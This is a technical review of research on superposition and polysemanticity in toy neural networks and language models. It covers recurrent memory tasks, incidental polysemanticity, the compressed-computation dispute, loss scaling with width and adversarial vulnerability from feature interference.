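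In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward in a hidden state. The network has to repeat each input after a delay of k steps, so it must remember several inputs at once. Sharma and colleagues treat the same input at different ages as different features. When the hidden state has only two dimensions, these features soon outnumber them.

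The best arrangement uses negative interference that adds no error, as in the 2022 model. An input that is not yet due points away from the readout, so the ReLU sets its contribution to zero. Only the input that is due points towards the readout. Sharma and colleagues showed this arrangement in the best of 100 networks, then trained 1,000 networks per setting to see how many developed the geometry they had described.

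| Type of network | Share of runs with the expected geometry |
|---|---|
| Linear throughout | 11.4% to 30.8% |
| Linear memory, ReLU readout | 20.6% to 53.5% |
| ReLU in both | 8.2% to 31.4% |

The ranges cover four delays and three levels of sparsity. In all but one of the 36 combinations, most networks failed the test for the geometry in the pictures. The exact percentages depend on rough cut-offs, such as how far the directions rotate between input and output, so some of the networks that failed may have come close to passing. Even so, the pictures are much better evidence about which arrangement has the lowest loss than about what a single run will produce. This matters for language models, because a developer can't train a frontier model 1,000 times and keep the best one.

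Very small networks may exaggerate the problem. Elhage and colleagues found that training was much harder with two hidden dimensions than with three. Sharma and colleagues trained 1,000 recurrent networks with 100 hidden dimensions. In all of them, the inputs that were not due pointed away from the readouts on average. Some networks still failed because the inputs that were due also pointed away. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the ReLU was blocking the training signal, since its slope is zero for negative inputs. When they replaced it with a leaky ReLU, which has a small slope there, no network failed in this way. The failures therefore came from the optimisation, since the features did not rule out a better solution.

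The best run also depends on what the designers allow training to adjust. Sharma and colleagues report that five features no longer form a regular pentagon if the readout is untied, and that the same happens in the 2022 model. The pictures of neurons depend on another restriction. If the hidden layer has both a ReLU and a bias, training makes the biases positive, so the neurons stay on and behave linearly. Elhage and colleagues therefore left out the hidden bias. They also kept the networks small, because with enough features a network could reproduce the effect of a bias by averaging over many of them. They call this tendency to avoid the ReLU "a significant mark against studying this toy model", and it is one reason they moved on to computing absolute values, which requires the ReLU.

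### Jumps during training

The final weights don't show how the network reached them. Elhage and colleagues tracked one network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs, measuring each feature's share of a dimension throughout training. Some features' shares jumped and swapped places, and the loss dropped suddenly at each jump. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these.

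The critical points that Chen and colleagues calculated may explain why this happens. The loss is almost flat near such a point, so a network there changes very slowly until it reaches a steeper slope. It can therefore spend a long time near an arrangement that isn't the best.

In another example, Elhage and colleagues gave a network three dimensions and two sets of three features, with the features in each set always active together. The network first learned a linear solution similar to that of principal component analysis. It later placed the features at the corners of an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set. This arrangement suits the data because features that occur together are at right angles to each other. Other runs also tended to end with an octahedron, but some took different routes.

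Sharma and colleagues also saw stages in the training of a linear recurrent network. The directions of all the inputs first lined up with the readout, then spread out in order of the inputs' age until they formed a spiral. A formula for the expected loss closely matched the measured loss throughout, but it calculates the loss from the current weights, so it doesn't predict which weights training will reach next.

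These observations show that stopping training before a jump would give a different geometry than stopping after it, even with the same data and loss function. A calculation of the optimum can't show this. The evidence comes from a few illustrative networks, so we can't infer from it how common large jumps are.

### Shared neurons without a shortage

A network may store two features on one neuron even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this in *Incidental polysemanticity*, using a variant of the 2022 model with at least as many neurons (m) as features (n). They removed the biases, presented one feature at a time, always with the value 1, and added a penalty on the sum of the absolute hidden-layer activations. The penalty favors using as few neurons as possible for each feature.

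Each feature starts with small random weights on all the neurons. While the feature's arrow is shorter than 1, the reconstruction loss increases each weight in proportion to its size, and the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. Leaving out a constant, the size of feature i's weight on neuron k changes at the rate

(1 − |Wᵢ|²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Weights larger than λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²) grow, and smaller ones shrink. As the arrow's length approaches 1, this threshold rises and eliminates more weights, until only one neuron is left. The winner is usually the neuron that had the largest weight at the start.

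Two features have the same initial favourite with probability 1/m. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, they interfere with each other, and one or both of the weights soon fall to zero. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and both features stay. Half of the collisions are of this second kind. With about n²/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

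n²/(4m)

For 256 features, this gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a network with 256 neurons, and 4 in a network with 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, and the results followed the formula. So even with 16 times as many neurons as features, a few neurons represented two features. Preventing this by widening the network would take on the order of n² neurons.

The shared neurons hold antipodal pairs, the arrangement that the 2022 model uses when it has too few dimensions. Here, because only one feature is active at a time, giving each feature its own neuron produces exactly the same loss, including the penalty, so the random starting weights determine which arrangement the network learns. An antipodal pair on a neuron is therefore not enough to show that the network had too few dimensions.

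One reader objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. The reader predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if features did occur together. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, because most unrelated features seldom occur together.

A short calculation suggests that two features could keep sharing a neuron even if they sometimes occur together. When both are active they partly cancel, so separate neurons would give a lower loss. But to move to another neuron, a feature has to build up a weight there from zero. If that weight is a, the penalty increases in proportion to a, while the benefit of less cancellation increases only in proportion to a². For small enough a, the penalty is larger and training pushes the weight back to zero. Co-occurrence might still prevent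 such pairs from forming, which would have to be tested.

The penalty is a more serious limitation. Without it, the hidden layer could be rotated freely, and it would mean little to say that a particular neuron had two features. Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't commonly use this penalty and that it isn't the main reason individual neurons matter in modern networks. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a workshop paper on the same idea, reports that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity, so the effect doesn't depend on this penalty. No one knows how many of the polysemantic neurons in language models arise this way, and Lecomte and colleagues leave open whether anyone could tell from the final weights alone.

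### Equal losses, different neurons

If chance and training settings can produce polysemantic neurons, other settings may prevent them. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) tested this on a network that has to recover 512 sparse features from 64 numbers. A fixed random matrix compresses the features before they reach the network, so training does not affect how they are stored. The network decodes them with a layer of ReLU neurons. In the main comparison this layer has 1,024 neurons, two for every feature, so neurons are plentiful even though input dimensions are scarce.

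Jermyn and colleagues activated each feature alone and called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response. Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, produced networks with almost the same loss but very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four had nearly monosemantic neurons.

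The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which filter out weak interference, so Jermyn and colleagues tried to produce such neurons deliberately. They started every bias near −1, so low that no neuron responded to any input. They then used weight decay to bring the biases slowly back towards zero until neurons began to respond and ordinary training could start. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the final network would minimise the original loss. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with slightly lower loss than before.

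The data and the loss had not changed, so the earlier polysemantic neurons were not a necessary response to sparse features. Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that the different solutions lie in separate valleys of the loss, because networks showed little sign of moving from one kind of solution to the other once the loss had levelled off. If so, training longer would not make up for an unlucky initialization.

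Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 64 neurons that responded to many features, roughly one for each input dimension. Together these neurons compute a linear function that adjusts the network's confidence in its output. Once a typical input had more active features than its 64 dimensions, the neurons became more polysemantic regardless of the starting biases.

When the network had to return the absolute values of the features, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, so the polysemantic ones were worse solutions. A negative starting bias was no longer enough by itself and had to be combined with a high learning rate or weaker weight decay. In both tasks, the number of polysemantic neurons depended on how the researchers trained the network, so counting them is a poor way to measure how much superposition the data require.

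### Random directions are already efficient

Researchers sometimes infer from low interference that training has found an efficient arrangement, but this inference needs a comparison with untrained directions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) makes that comparison for linear readouts.

Suppose n features share m dimensions, and a linear readout is scaled so that each feature, when active alone at a value of 1, produces an output of 1 for itself. The outputs it produces for other features are called cross-talk. Whatever the directions, the average squared cross-talk can't be lower than

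(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

How close a set of directions comes to this bound depends only on how evenly it divides the space. The leverage score introduced earlier, hᵢ, measures this as feature i's largest share along any direction. If a network reads feature i along that direction and scales the output for i to 1, the squared outputs for all features add up to 1/hᵢ. Feature i accounts for 1 of this, so the cross-talk is

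1/hᵢ − 1

When the directions span the space, the leverages add up to m, so one feature can have more only if others have less. For example, if four features in two dimensions each have a leverage of 1/2, as in two antipodal pairs, the squared cross-talk adds up to 4, which is the lower bound. If two features have 3/4 and two have 1/4, the total rises to 6.67, because cross-talk increases more for the features with less leverage than it decreases for the others. The ratio of the actual cross-talk to the bound is 1 when all the leverages are equal and higher otherwise.

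Random directions divide a large space almost evenly, since no feature has an advantage over the rest. In seven sets of random directions, Borobia and colleagues measured ratios from 1.0000 to 1.0005. A trained network with a ratio of 1.001 would therefore be close to the theoretical optimum but slightly worse than random directions. Ivanov and colleagues' narrowest networks were weak evidence for the same reason. A high ratio can still indicate a bad arrangement, and some of the 400 small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained had ratios above 18.

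Borobia and colleagues also examined 40 matrices from published work, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from inside a language model. All 40 had higher ratios than random directions of the same shape, ranging from 1.0055 to 1.2018. On this measure, training had moved the directions away from the most even arrangement. They also calculated how many features can be active before a linear rule is no longer guaranteed to recover every feature. For each published matrix, this limit was 4 to 40 features lower than for its random counterpart. The limit describes the worst case for a single feature, so it doesn't show that the matrices perform badly on ordinary text.

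The unevenness could have come from the language model or from fitting a sparse autoencoder to it. To separate these, Borobia and colleagues examined autoencoders trained the same way on a copy of the model with random weights. In all ten layers they compared, the ratio fell to between 1.0038 and 1.0065. These values are still above those for random directions, so fitting an autoencoder may add a little unevenness, but most of the excess in these layers depends on what the language model has learned.

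An uneven division isn't necessarily a fault. When one feature in the 2022 pentagon became more common, it got more room, and a language model might likewise benefit from giving some features more room than others. To confirm this, researchers would need to check whether the features with more room are more common or more useful for prediction, because the leverages alone don't show that.

### Structure in random layers and frozen autoencoders

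Random weights can also make it look as though a network has learned to compute something. Even when a layer's weights are random, a linear readout can sometimes tell whether two features are both present (their logical AND). A researcher who finds such a readout in a trained network therefore can't conclude from that alone that the layer learned to combine the features during training.

A layer with random weights can provide the same information. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are on/off features, and each neuron's weight on each feature is randomly +1 or −1. If no other features are active, there are four kinds of neuron.

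| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Output of the neuron |
|---|---|
| +1, +1 | x₁ + x₂ |
| +1, −1 | x₁ − x₁x₂ |
| −1, +1 | x₂ − x₁x₂ |
| −1, −1 | 0 |

The product x₁x₂ is 1 only when both features are present, so it is their AND. A readout can obtain it by taking the output of a neuron in the first row, subtracting the outputs of neurons in the second and third rows, and halving the result. Other active features add noise, which the readout can reduce by averaging over many neurons of each kind. A different readout from the same layer can obtain the AND of any other pair. Kaarel Hänni and colleagues have shown that, with enough neurons and sparse enough features, linear readouts can recover all the pairwise ANDs from a random layer. Finding an AND in a trained layer is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to compute it, unless the readout is more accurate than it would be for a random layer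 or later layers are shown to use the result.

Sparse autoencoders need a similar comparison. Researchers often judge an autoencoder's directions by how well a short description predicts when each direction is active, or by how the model's output changes when they edit its activations along that direction. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points, and that these scored close to fully trained ones on several such evaluations.

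This control differs from the one Borobia and colleagues used. They randomised the language model and trained the autoencoder normally, which shows how much of the result depends on what the model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and nearly froze the autoencoder's directions, which shows how much depends on finding the right directions. The nearly frozen autoencoders still scored highly, so a good score on these evaluations is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the model itself uses. The high scores don't mean that the model has no features, because it was full of learned structure and the autoencoders could still learn when each direction should be active.

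## What did the dispute over computing with too few neurons show?

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues also reported computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more functions of sparse features than it has neurons. Other researchers later built a toy model that seemed to do the same, but it succeeded because of a side effect of its design that they had not noticed.

### Absolute values with 40 neurons

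In the 2022 experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of every feature, with feature values between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network needs two neurons per feature if features don't share them, and a network with three features and six neurons learned this arrangement. The researchers then gave 100 features only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing. Each neuron responded to a single feature when the features were common, but many neurons responded to several when the features were sparse enough.

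One way for two features to share a neuron used lopsided weights. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 2 from feature 1 and −½ from feature 2, and outgoing weights of ½ to output 1 and 2 to output 2. If feature 2 is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, so it adds the correct value of 1 to output 2 and a small error of ¼ to output 1. If feature 1 is 1, the activation is 2, so the neuron adds the correct value of 1 to output 1 but a large error of 4 to output 2. A second neuron prevents this large error by pushing output 2 below zero whenever feature 1 is positive, and the ReLU on the output then sets it to zero.

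The evidence for sharing neurons came from the weights. Elhage and colleagues warned that they couldn't measure the benefit of sharing by comparing losses at different sparsities, because changing the sparsity also changes the task. Comparing the network with one that shares no neurons, on the same data, would avoid this problem.

### Fifty neurons and a baseline

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, although their main interest was a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. To test the method on a network with more mechanisms than neurons, they used one with 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1 and only 50 ReLU neurons. For each input xᵢ, the network had to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ).

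A fixed random matrix assigns each input a unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional space. The neurons read from this space and add their results to it, while a residual connection carries the original vector past them unchanged. The network then reads each output along the matching input's unit vector. The residual connection was supposed to supply xᵢ, and the neurons were supposed to supply ReLU(xᵢ).

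The obvious solution without sharing gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the ReLUs of the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, its value is negative half the time, and ReLU(x) is then zero, so there is no error. Otherwise the squared error is x², which averages 1/3. The average error for an ignored feature is therefore 1/6. Half the features have no error at all, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.0833. (This figure and the losses compared with it are divided by p, the activation probability.)

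The trained network beat this baseline, and it used its neurons for all 100 features instead of favouring 50. Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead. Their method split the network into components that each handled one feature, and switching off unrelated components usually changed the output little. Nothing in these results suggested that the network was doing a different task from the one they intended.

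### The unintended target

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random directions. In 1,000 dimensions, 100 random directions are nearly perpendicular, but not exactly. When the network reads output i from the residual connection, it gets xᵢ plus a little of every other active input. If Wₑ is the matrix of random directions, the connection supplies WₑᵀWₑx instead of x. The neurons have to make up the difference between this and the target:

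x + ReLU(x) − WₑᵀWₑx = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − WₑᵀWₑ

The diagonal of M is zero because every direction has length 1. The other entries are typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03, in size, and each one mixes an input into the output for a different input. The neurons were therefore learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where the second term was unintended.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network on this combined target and reproduced the original results. They could now change M alone. The first version of their study, *Compressed computation is probably not computation in superposition* (2025), gives the loss of the original trained network as about 0.06. When they set M to zero, the network's loss on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.0833. When they filled M with random numbers, the advantage returned. It grew with the size of those numbers until they reached about 0.03, then shrank.

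Braun and colleagues had suggested that the mixing helped the network reach a good solution but wasn't the source of the lower loss. If so, a network trained with mixing should keep its advantage on clean labels. Bhagat and colleagues tested this, and the loss rose to the baseline or above as soon as they switched to clean labels.

Adding a term to the target lowers the loss because the outputs are a linear function of the 50 neurons. Whatever the neurons compute, the outputs can vary along only 50 directions, and the network can't reproduce any part of the target outside those directions. On the clean task, the 100 target values are independent and equally variable, so any 50 directions miss about half of the total variance. The loss therefore can't be lower than 1/12 − p/32, which is 0.0827 at p = 0.02. No way of sharing neurons could have beaten the baseline by more than this small margin,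 so the failure on clean labels can be derived without training a network.

Mixing makes the target larger along some directions and smaller along others, so a network can keep the 50 directions where it is largest and lose less than half. The trained networks did roughly this, since their neurons' incoming and outgoing weights lay mostly in the 50 directions that M enlarges.

A rough calculation also gives the best amount of mixing. Suppose that one input is active at a time, that M is symmetric with random entries of typical size σ, and that all the incoming weights are non-negative, as most were in the trained networks. The loss is then at best about

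(1 − 17σ + 300σ²) / 12

The middle term is how much the uneven directions reduce the loss, and the last is how much mixing that the neurons can't reproduce adds to it. The loss is lowest at σ = 0.028, where it is 0.063. Both numbers are close to the measured ones.

The random directions in the 2025 model gave σ ≈ 0.032, which is almost ideal for exploiting the mixing. Bhagat and colleagues called this a coincidence in the first version of their study. However, Braun and colleagues had chosen 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the baseline at that width, and choosing on this basis favours widths at which mixing helps. They correctly believed that interference made narrower spaces do worse, but without any interference the advantage would also have disappeared.

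Bhagat and colleagues also explained the puzzle about sparsity. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity used to train it. Networks trained on rare inputs learned to use the mixing, while those trained with p above about 0.2 mostly gave 50 features a neuron each and added a constant to the other outputs. The latter networks beat the baseline on dense data for a different and less interesting reason.

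Some of the network's behaviour is still unexplained. Bhagat and colleagues built weights by hand from M alone. These weights beat the baseline for a range of σ, but they had a higher loss than the trained network's weights and were less sparse. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single training runs without error bars. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the algebra that puts M into the target holds for every run.

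### Changing the loss

The limit on the clean task applies to squared error, so another loss might still reward sharing. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) replaced squared error with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily than small ones. In a post about the paper, they credit Bushnaq, who helped design the 2025 model, with the idea of changing the loss. Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers, so much of the correction came from people who had worked on the original.

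Raising errors to the fourth power, instead of squaring them, should favour a network that shares its neurons among all the features. Suppose only one of 100 inputs is active, with the value 1. If the network gives neurons to only half the features, the error is 1 when the active feature is one it ignores and 0 otherwise, so the average is ½ under either loss. A network that shares its neurons evenly could output ½ for the active feature and spread small errors over the other 99 outputs. Its squared errors would be ¼ for the active feature and ¼ for the rest combined, which also adds up to ½, so squared error doesn't favour either solution. With fourth powers the total is only about 0.06, nearly all of it from the active feature.

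This tie applies to inputs with one active feature. If a positive and a negative input feed the same neuron, they partly cancel before the ReLU, so squared error is lower with separate neurons.

Linda and Phil found a similar tie in a 2026 study of even smaller networks with linear readouts. For three features in two dimensions, with one active at a time, arranging the features in a triangle gives the same squared error as dropping one. Training these networks on squared error produced no consistent arrangement, while training on the fourth-power loss produced a clear pattern. The tie depends on the linear readout, whereas the original 2022 model and the absolute-value network had a ReLU on the output.

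Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), and trained 50 neurons on 100 features with p = 0.02. With squared error, the network learned to compute the target for only half the features. With the fourth-power loss, it computed the target about equally well for all 100. The difference held across ten random starts, and exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also gave similar accuracy across features.

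In the fourth-power network, each feature had large positive weights to between five and seven neurons and small negative weights to the rest. Each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features. This pattern resembles the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues designed by hand for computing in superposition, although their construction combines on/off features and this network computes ReLUs of continuous values.

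Several interventions support this account. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced on its neurons and moved them to the neurons of another feature with the same number of neurons. The second feature's output was then always the largest. The readout therefore identifies a feature from the set of neurons that are active, largely regardless of how strongly each one responds.

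They also rebuilt the network from its code and three numbers: one incoming weight for a feature's own neurons, one for all the others, and a scale for the readout. This raised the loss by only 13%, whereas giving neurons to half the features would have made it about 28 times as high. Codes they designed to have little overlap between features did about as well as the learned one. They still can't fully explain why the trained weights vary within a feature's code.

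They then restored the random directions in 1,000 dimensions, without the residual connection, and got the same solution. Replacing the readout with one that removes all cross-talk between those directions changed the loss by less than 1%. This network's success therefore can't come from the flaw in the 2025 model.

But sharing doesn't make the 50 neurons more accurate in total. For a lone positive input, the fourth-power network outputs about 0.81 of the correct value. With only 50 neurons, outputs that strong must cause interference in other outputs. For an input of 1, the squared errors add up to at least 0.69, compared with an average of 0.5 for the network that ignores half the features. The fourth-power network avoids complete failures but makes many small errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on which kind of error does more harm.

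### The same comparison in 400 networks

Borobia and colleagues compared the two losses in 400 small networks with 50 to 400 neurons. They scored each network by how many on/off features can be active before a linear rule fails in the worst case. For example, a score of 4.5 means detection is possible with up to four active features but not always with five. The scores below are for networks with twice as many features as neurons.

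| Neurons | Squared error | Fourth power | Untrained random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

On this measure, training with squared error was worse than not training. Some features ended up with such small weights that other features could hide them as soon as two features were active. The squared-error networks are the ones mentioned earlier with cross-talk more than 18 times the theoretical minimum, while the fourth-power networks were within 0.1% of it.

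The fourth-power result is less impressive when compared with random weights than when compared with squared error. Training improved the score by a factor of 1.42 at 50 neurons but only 1.18 at 400. Borobia and colleagues trained every width for the same number of steps, so they can't tell whether the benefit shrinks with width or the larger networks needed more training.

### Is it fair to choose the loss?

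Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the loss because they wanted computation in superposition and squared error didn't produce it. This looks uncomfortably like choosing 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the baseline there. The arithmetic for a single input shows that the preference for sharing also follows largely from the loss. Training contributed the particular solution, a nearly regular code with a handful of neurons per feature, which the arithmetic doesn't predict.

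The two choices differ in what the researchers knew about their effects. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim state that their result depends on the loss, and they showed that the result doesn't require a particular exponent. They also tested how the network works instead of inferring it from a low loss. In the 2025 model, nobody knew that the random directions had changed the target, so the advantage over the baseline looked like evidence of shared computation.

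Choosing the loss is reasonable when building a test case for methods of taking networks apart, because a test case doesn't need a typical loss. That was the original purpose of the 2025 model, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use theirs the same way. The result also supports the claim that training can produce shared computation when the loss penalizes large errors heavily enough. It is weak evidence about language models, because developers train them mainly with cross-entropy.

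A network in Gibson's *Neural networks learn Bloom filters* (2026) is closer to that case. It receives a weighted sum of the vectors for a few tokens and has to give those tokens equal probability and all others none. Gibson trained it with a loss that differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so the choice of loss is much easier to defend. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the token vectors have dimensions.

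The network learned to assign each token a small set of neurons. Its hidden layer marks every neuron that belongs to at least one of the input tokens, and a token gets a high score if all its neurons are marked. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set, works the same way. It never misses an item that is present, but it sometimes accepts an absent item because other items have made all the same marks. Gibson found rare false positives of this kind in the trained network. The explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for how nearly equal the probabilities are.

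Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim credit Gibson with the first toy model to learn computation in superposition through training. There is a good case that the absolute-value network of 2022 did so earlier, and Shi and colleagues count it as a trained example. Together, the three cases show that sharing doesn't require the fourth power, since the 2022 network used squared error with a ReLU on the output and Gibson's used probabilities.

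Avoiding squared error does not guarantee sharing either. When Linda and Phil scored each feature as a separate yes-or-no question, networks with four or five features in two dimensions mostly kept two and dropped the others. Whether sharing occurs therefore depends on the combination of task, readout and loss.

Unlike language models, all these models are scored directly on the features they compute, or on tokens that correspond to those features one for one. Whether language model training favours a few exact computations or many rough ones depends on how later layers use the results, so this can't be tested in a model with a single layer of neurons.

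## How much support do real networks give the toy models?

A toy model can be a good guide to language models even if most of its results follow from its assumptions, as long as language models behave as it predicts. Several groups have looked for such agreement, and most found some. Agreement is stronger evidence if the researchers didn't know the result when they built the model, and if rival explanations predict something different.

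### Facts that were already known

Elhage and colleagues thought the best validation of their toy models was that the models are consistent with four observations about neurons in real networks. Polysemantic neurons exist, and they often share a layer with monosemantic ones. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, and neurons in the early layers of transformers are extremely polysemantic.

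Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for the toy models, because they prompted the superposition hypothesis. The mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons is slightly better evidence, because nobody built it into the toy networks. But Jermyn and colleagues and Lecomte and colleagues showed in their own networks that learning rates and random starting weights can also produce a mixture, so it isn't evidence of a shortage of neurons in particular.

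The trend across the layers of InceptionV1 looks more like a real prediction. If the later layers are harder to read because their features are rarer, they should be just as hard to read in another network of the same size trained on the same images. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer seemed interpretable, but in the improved version 99–100% were. Better tools account for part of the difference, because the older ones had made the late layers look less interpretable than they were. Still, the features in the images were as rare as before, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

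Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated features when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have done so most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. The standard toy model can't do this, because its features are independent and don't belong to broader categories. Toy networks with correlated features did do something similar, merging a pair of features into one direction when they had little room.

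### Loss and width

Larger language models have lower loss, but Elhage and colleagues didn't design their model to explain this. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore kept the 2022 network but made some features much rarer than others. Feature i occurs with probability proportional to 1/i^α, so frequencies fall more steeply when α is larger. They then measured how quickly the loss falls as the width m grows, assuming the loss is proportional to 1/m raised to some exponent.

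If the network stores only the most common features, its loss depends on the total frequency of the features it drops. This gives an exponent of about α − 1 when α is above 1. If the network stores every feature, the loss comes from overlaps between their directions, and the exponent is about 1 over a wide range of frequencies. When frequencies fall more steeply, with α above 1.5, the exponent is roughly 2(α − 1), probably because most of the remaining loss then comes from rare features with large overlaps. Liu and colleagues fitted this rule to their results and can't derive the transition.

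Weight decay controls how many features the network stores. A setting of 0.1 shrinks the weights, and the network drops most features. A setting of −1 pulls each feature's vector towards length 1, so the network stores nearly all of them. Strong superposition in these runs was therefore a design choice. Even random vectors of length 1 in m dimensions have squared overlaps of about 1/m on average, so the exponent of 1 mostly follows from geometry.

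Developers usually train language models with positive weight decay, which suppresses superposition in this toy model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't studied why language models would have strong superposition anyway. They suggest that the cross-entropy loss may encourage it, or that language models may be wide enough to keep the overlaps small. They estimate that about m²/2 directions can be nearly perpendicular in m dimensions. For Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, that is about 8.4 million directions, far more than its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

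Liu and colleagues compared the toy model with language models by treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature, with its direction given by the corresponding row of the matrix that produces the model's output scores. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. This is weak evidence that the models had learned an efficient arrangement, because random rows would show the same trend.

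The losses are more informative. Liu and colleagues split each loss into a part that depends on width and a constant for the model family and test text. The width-dependent part fell as width increased, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply 0.88 ± 0.06. The toy model predicts an exponent of 1, which means that doubling the width removes 50% of the width-dependent loss. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling removes 47%. The exponent could have been far from 1, so this result is a success for the toy model.

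But the agreement depends on treating tokens as the features. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so a network that stored only the most common tokens would improve very slowly with width. This seems to rule out weak superposition. However, the loss may instead depend on more abstract features, whose α is unknown. If their α were 1.91, weak superposition would also give an exponent of 0.91.

Wider models also tend to have more layers. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as the width m to the power 2.52. Since this number is roughly proportional to m² times the number of layers, doubling the width goes with about 43% more layers. Liu and colleagues argue that if developers balance width and depth well, the losses due to each should fall at similar rates. That may be true, but it is an extra assumption, because the toy model has no depth.

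At least one other theory predicts that loss is inversely proportional to width. It assumes that many parts of a network perform the same task with independent noise, so averaging their outputs reduces the error. Liu and colleagues object that this applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. By Orzack and Sober's standard, an exponent that both theories predict isn't evidence for one over the other. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support an interpretation of the output layer but don't identify what drives the loss of the whole network. They propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary the width or the feature statistics.

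### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes these attacks easier. If many features overlap with a target feature, an attacker can change each of them a little, and their interference adds up in the target's output. In their toy model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition appeared.

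Much of this rise follows from the definition of capacity. If an attacker changes the input by a vector of length ε and the ReLU is not cutting off the output for feature i, the largest possible change in that output is

ε|Wᵢ|² / √Cᵢ

For arrows of length 1, this is ε without overlap, 1.4ε for an antipodal pair and 2.2ε when five features share each dimension equally. Arrows longer than 1, which compensate for negative biases, increase it further. The toy result therefore shows that superposition can make a network vulnerable, but not that it explains why image classifiers are vulnerable.

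Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied networks that must say which of k classes has the most evidence in the input. The network is linear and squeezes the evidence through m dimensions. In a linear network, the most efficient way to turn class j into class k is to change the input in proportion to

Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

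where Wₑ is the encoder and the w's are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. If the classes overlap, this attack also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, which would explain why adversarial changes look arbitrary.

Attacks found by a standard search matched this formula closely. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random changes. However, the formula gives the steepest direction for any linear classifier, with or without superposition, so the match mostly shows that the search worked.

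A control with as many dimensions as classes (m = k) is also less informative than it appears. Stevinson and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct answer, recalculated from the altered input. When m = k, a well-trained network can store the evidence for each class exactly. Any change to the input that alters its answer then alters the correct answer too, so attacks fail by definition. The control confirms that the bottleneck causes the vulnerability in this task, but an image classifier has no formula for recalculating the correct answer.

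The results on how attacks transfer between networks are harder to derive from the models' assumptions. Attacks designed for one network worked on another between 5% and 98% of the time, and the rate rose as the two networks' feature arrangements became more alike. Since correlations in the data make those arrangements more alike, this could explain why the same attack often fools networks trained by different people.

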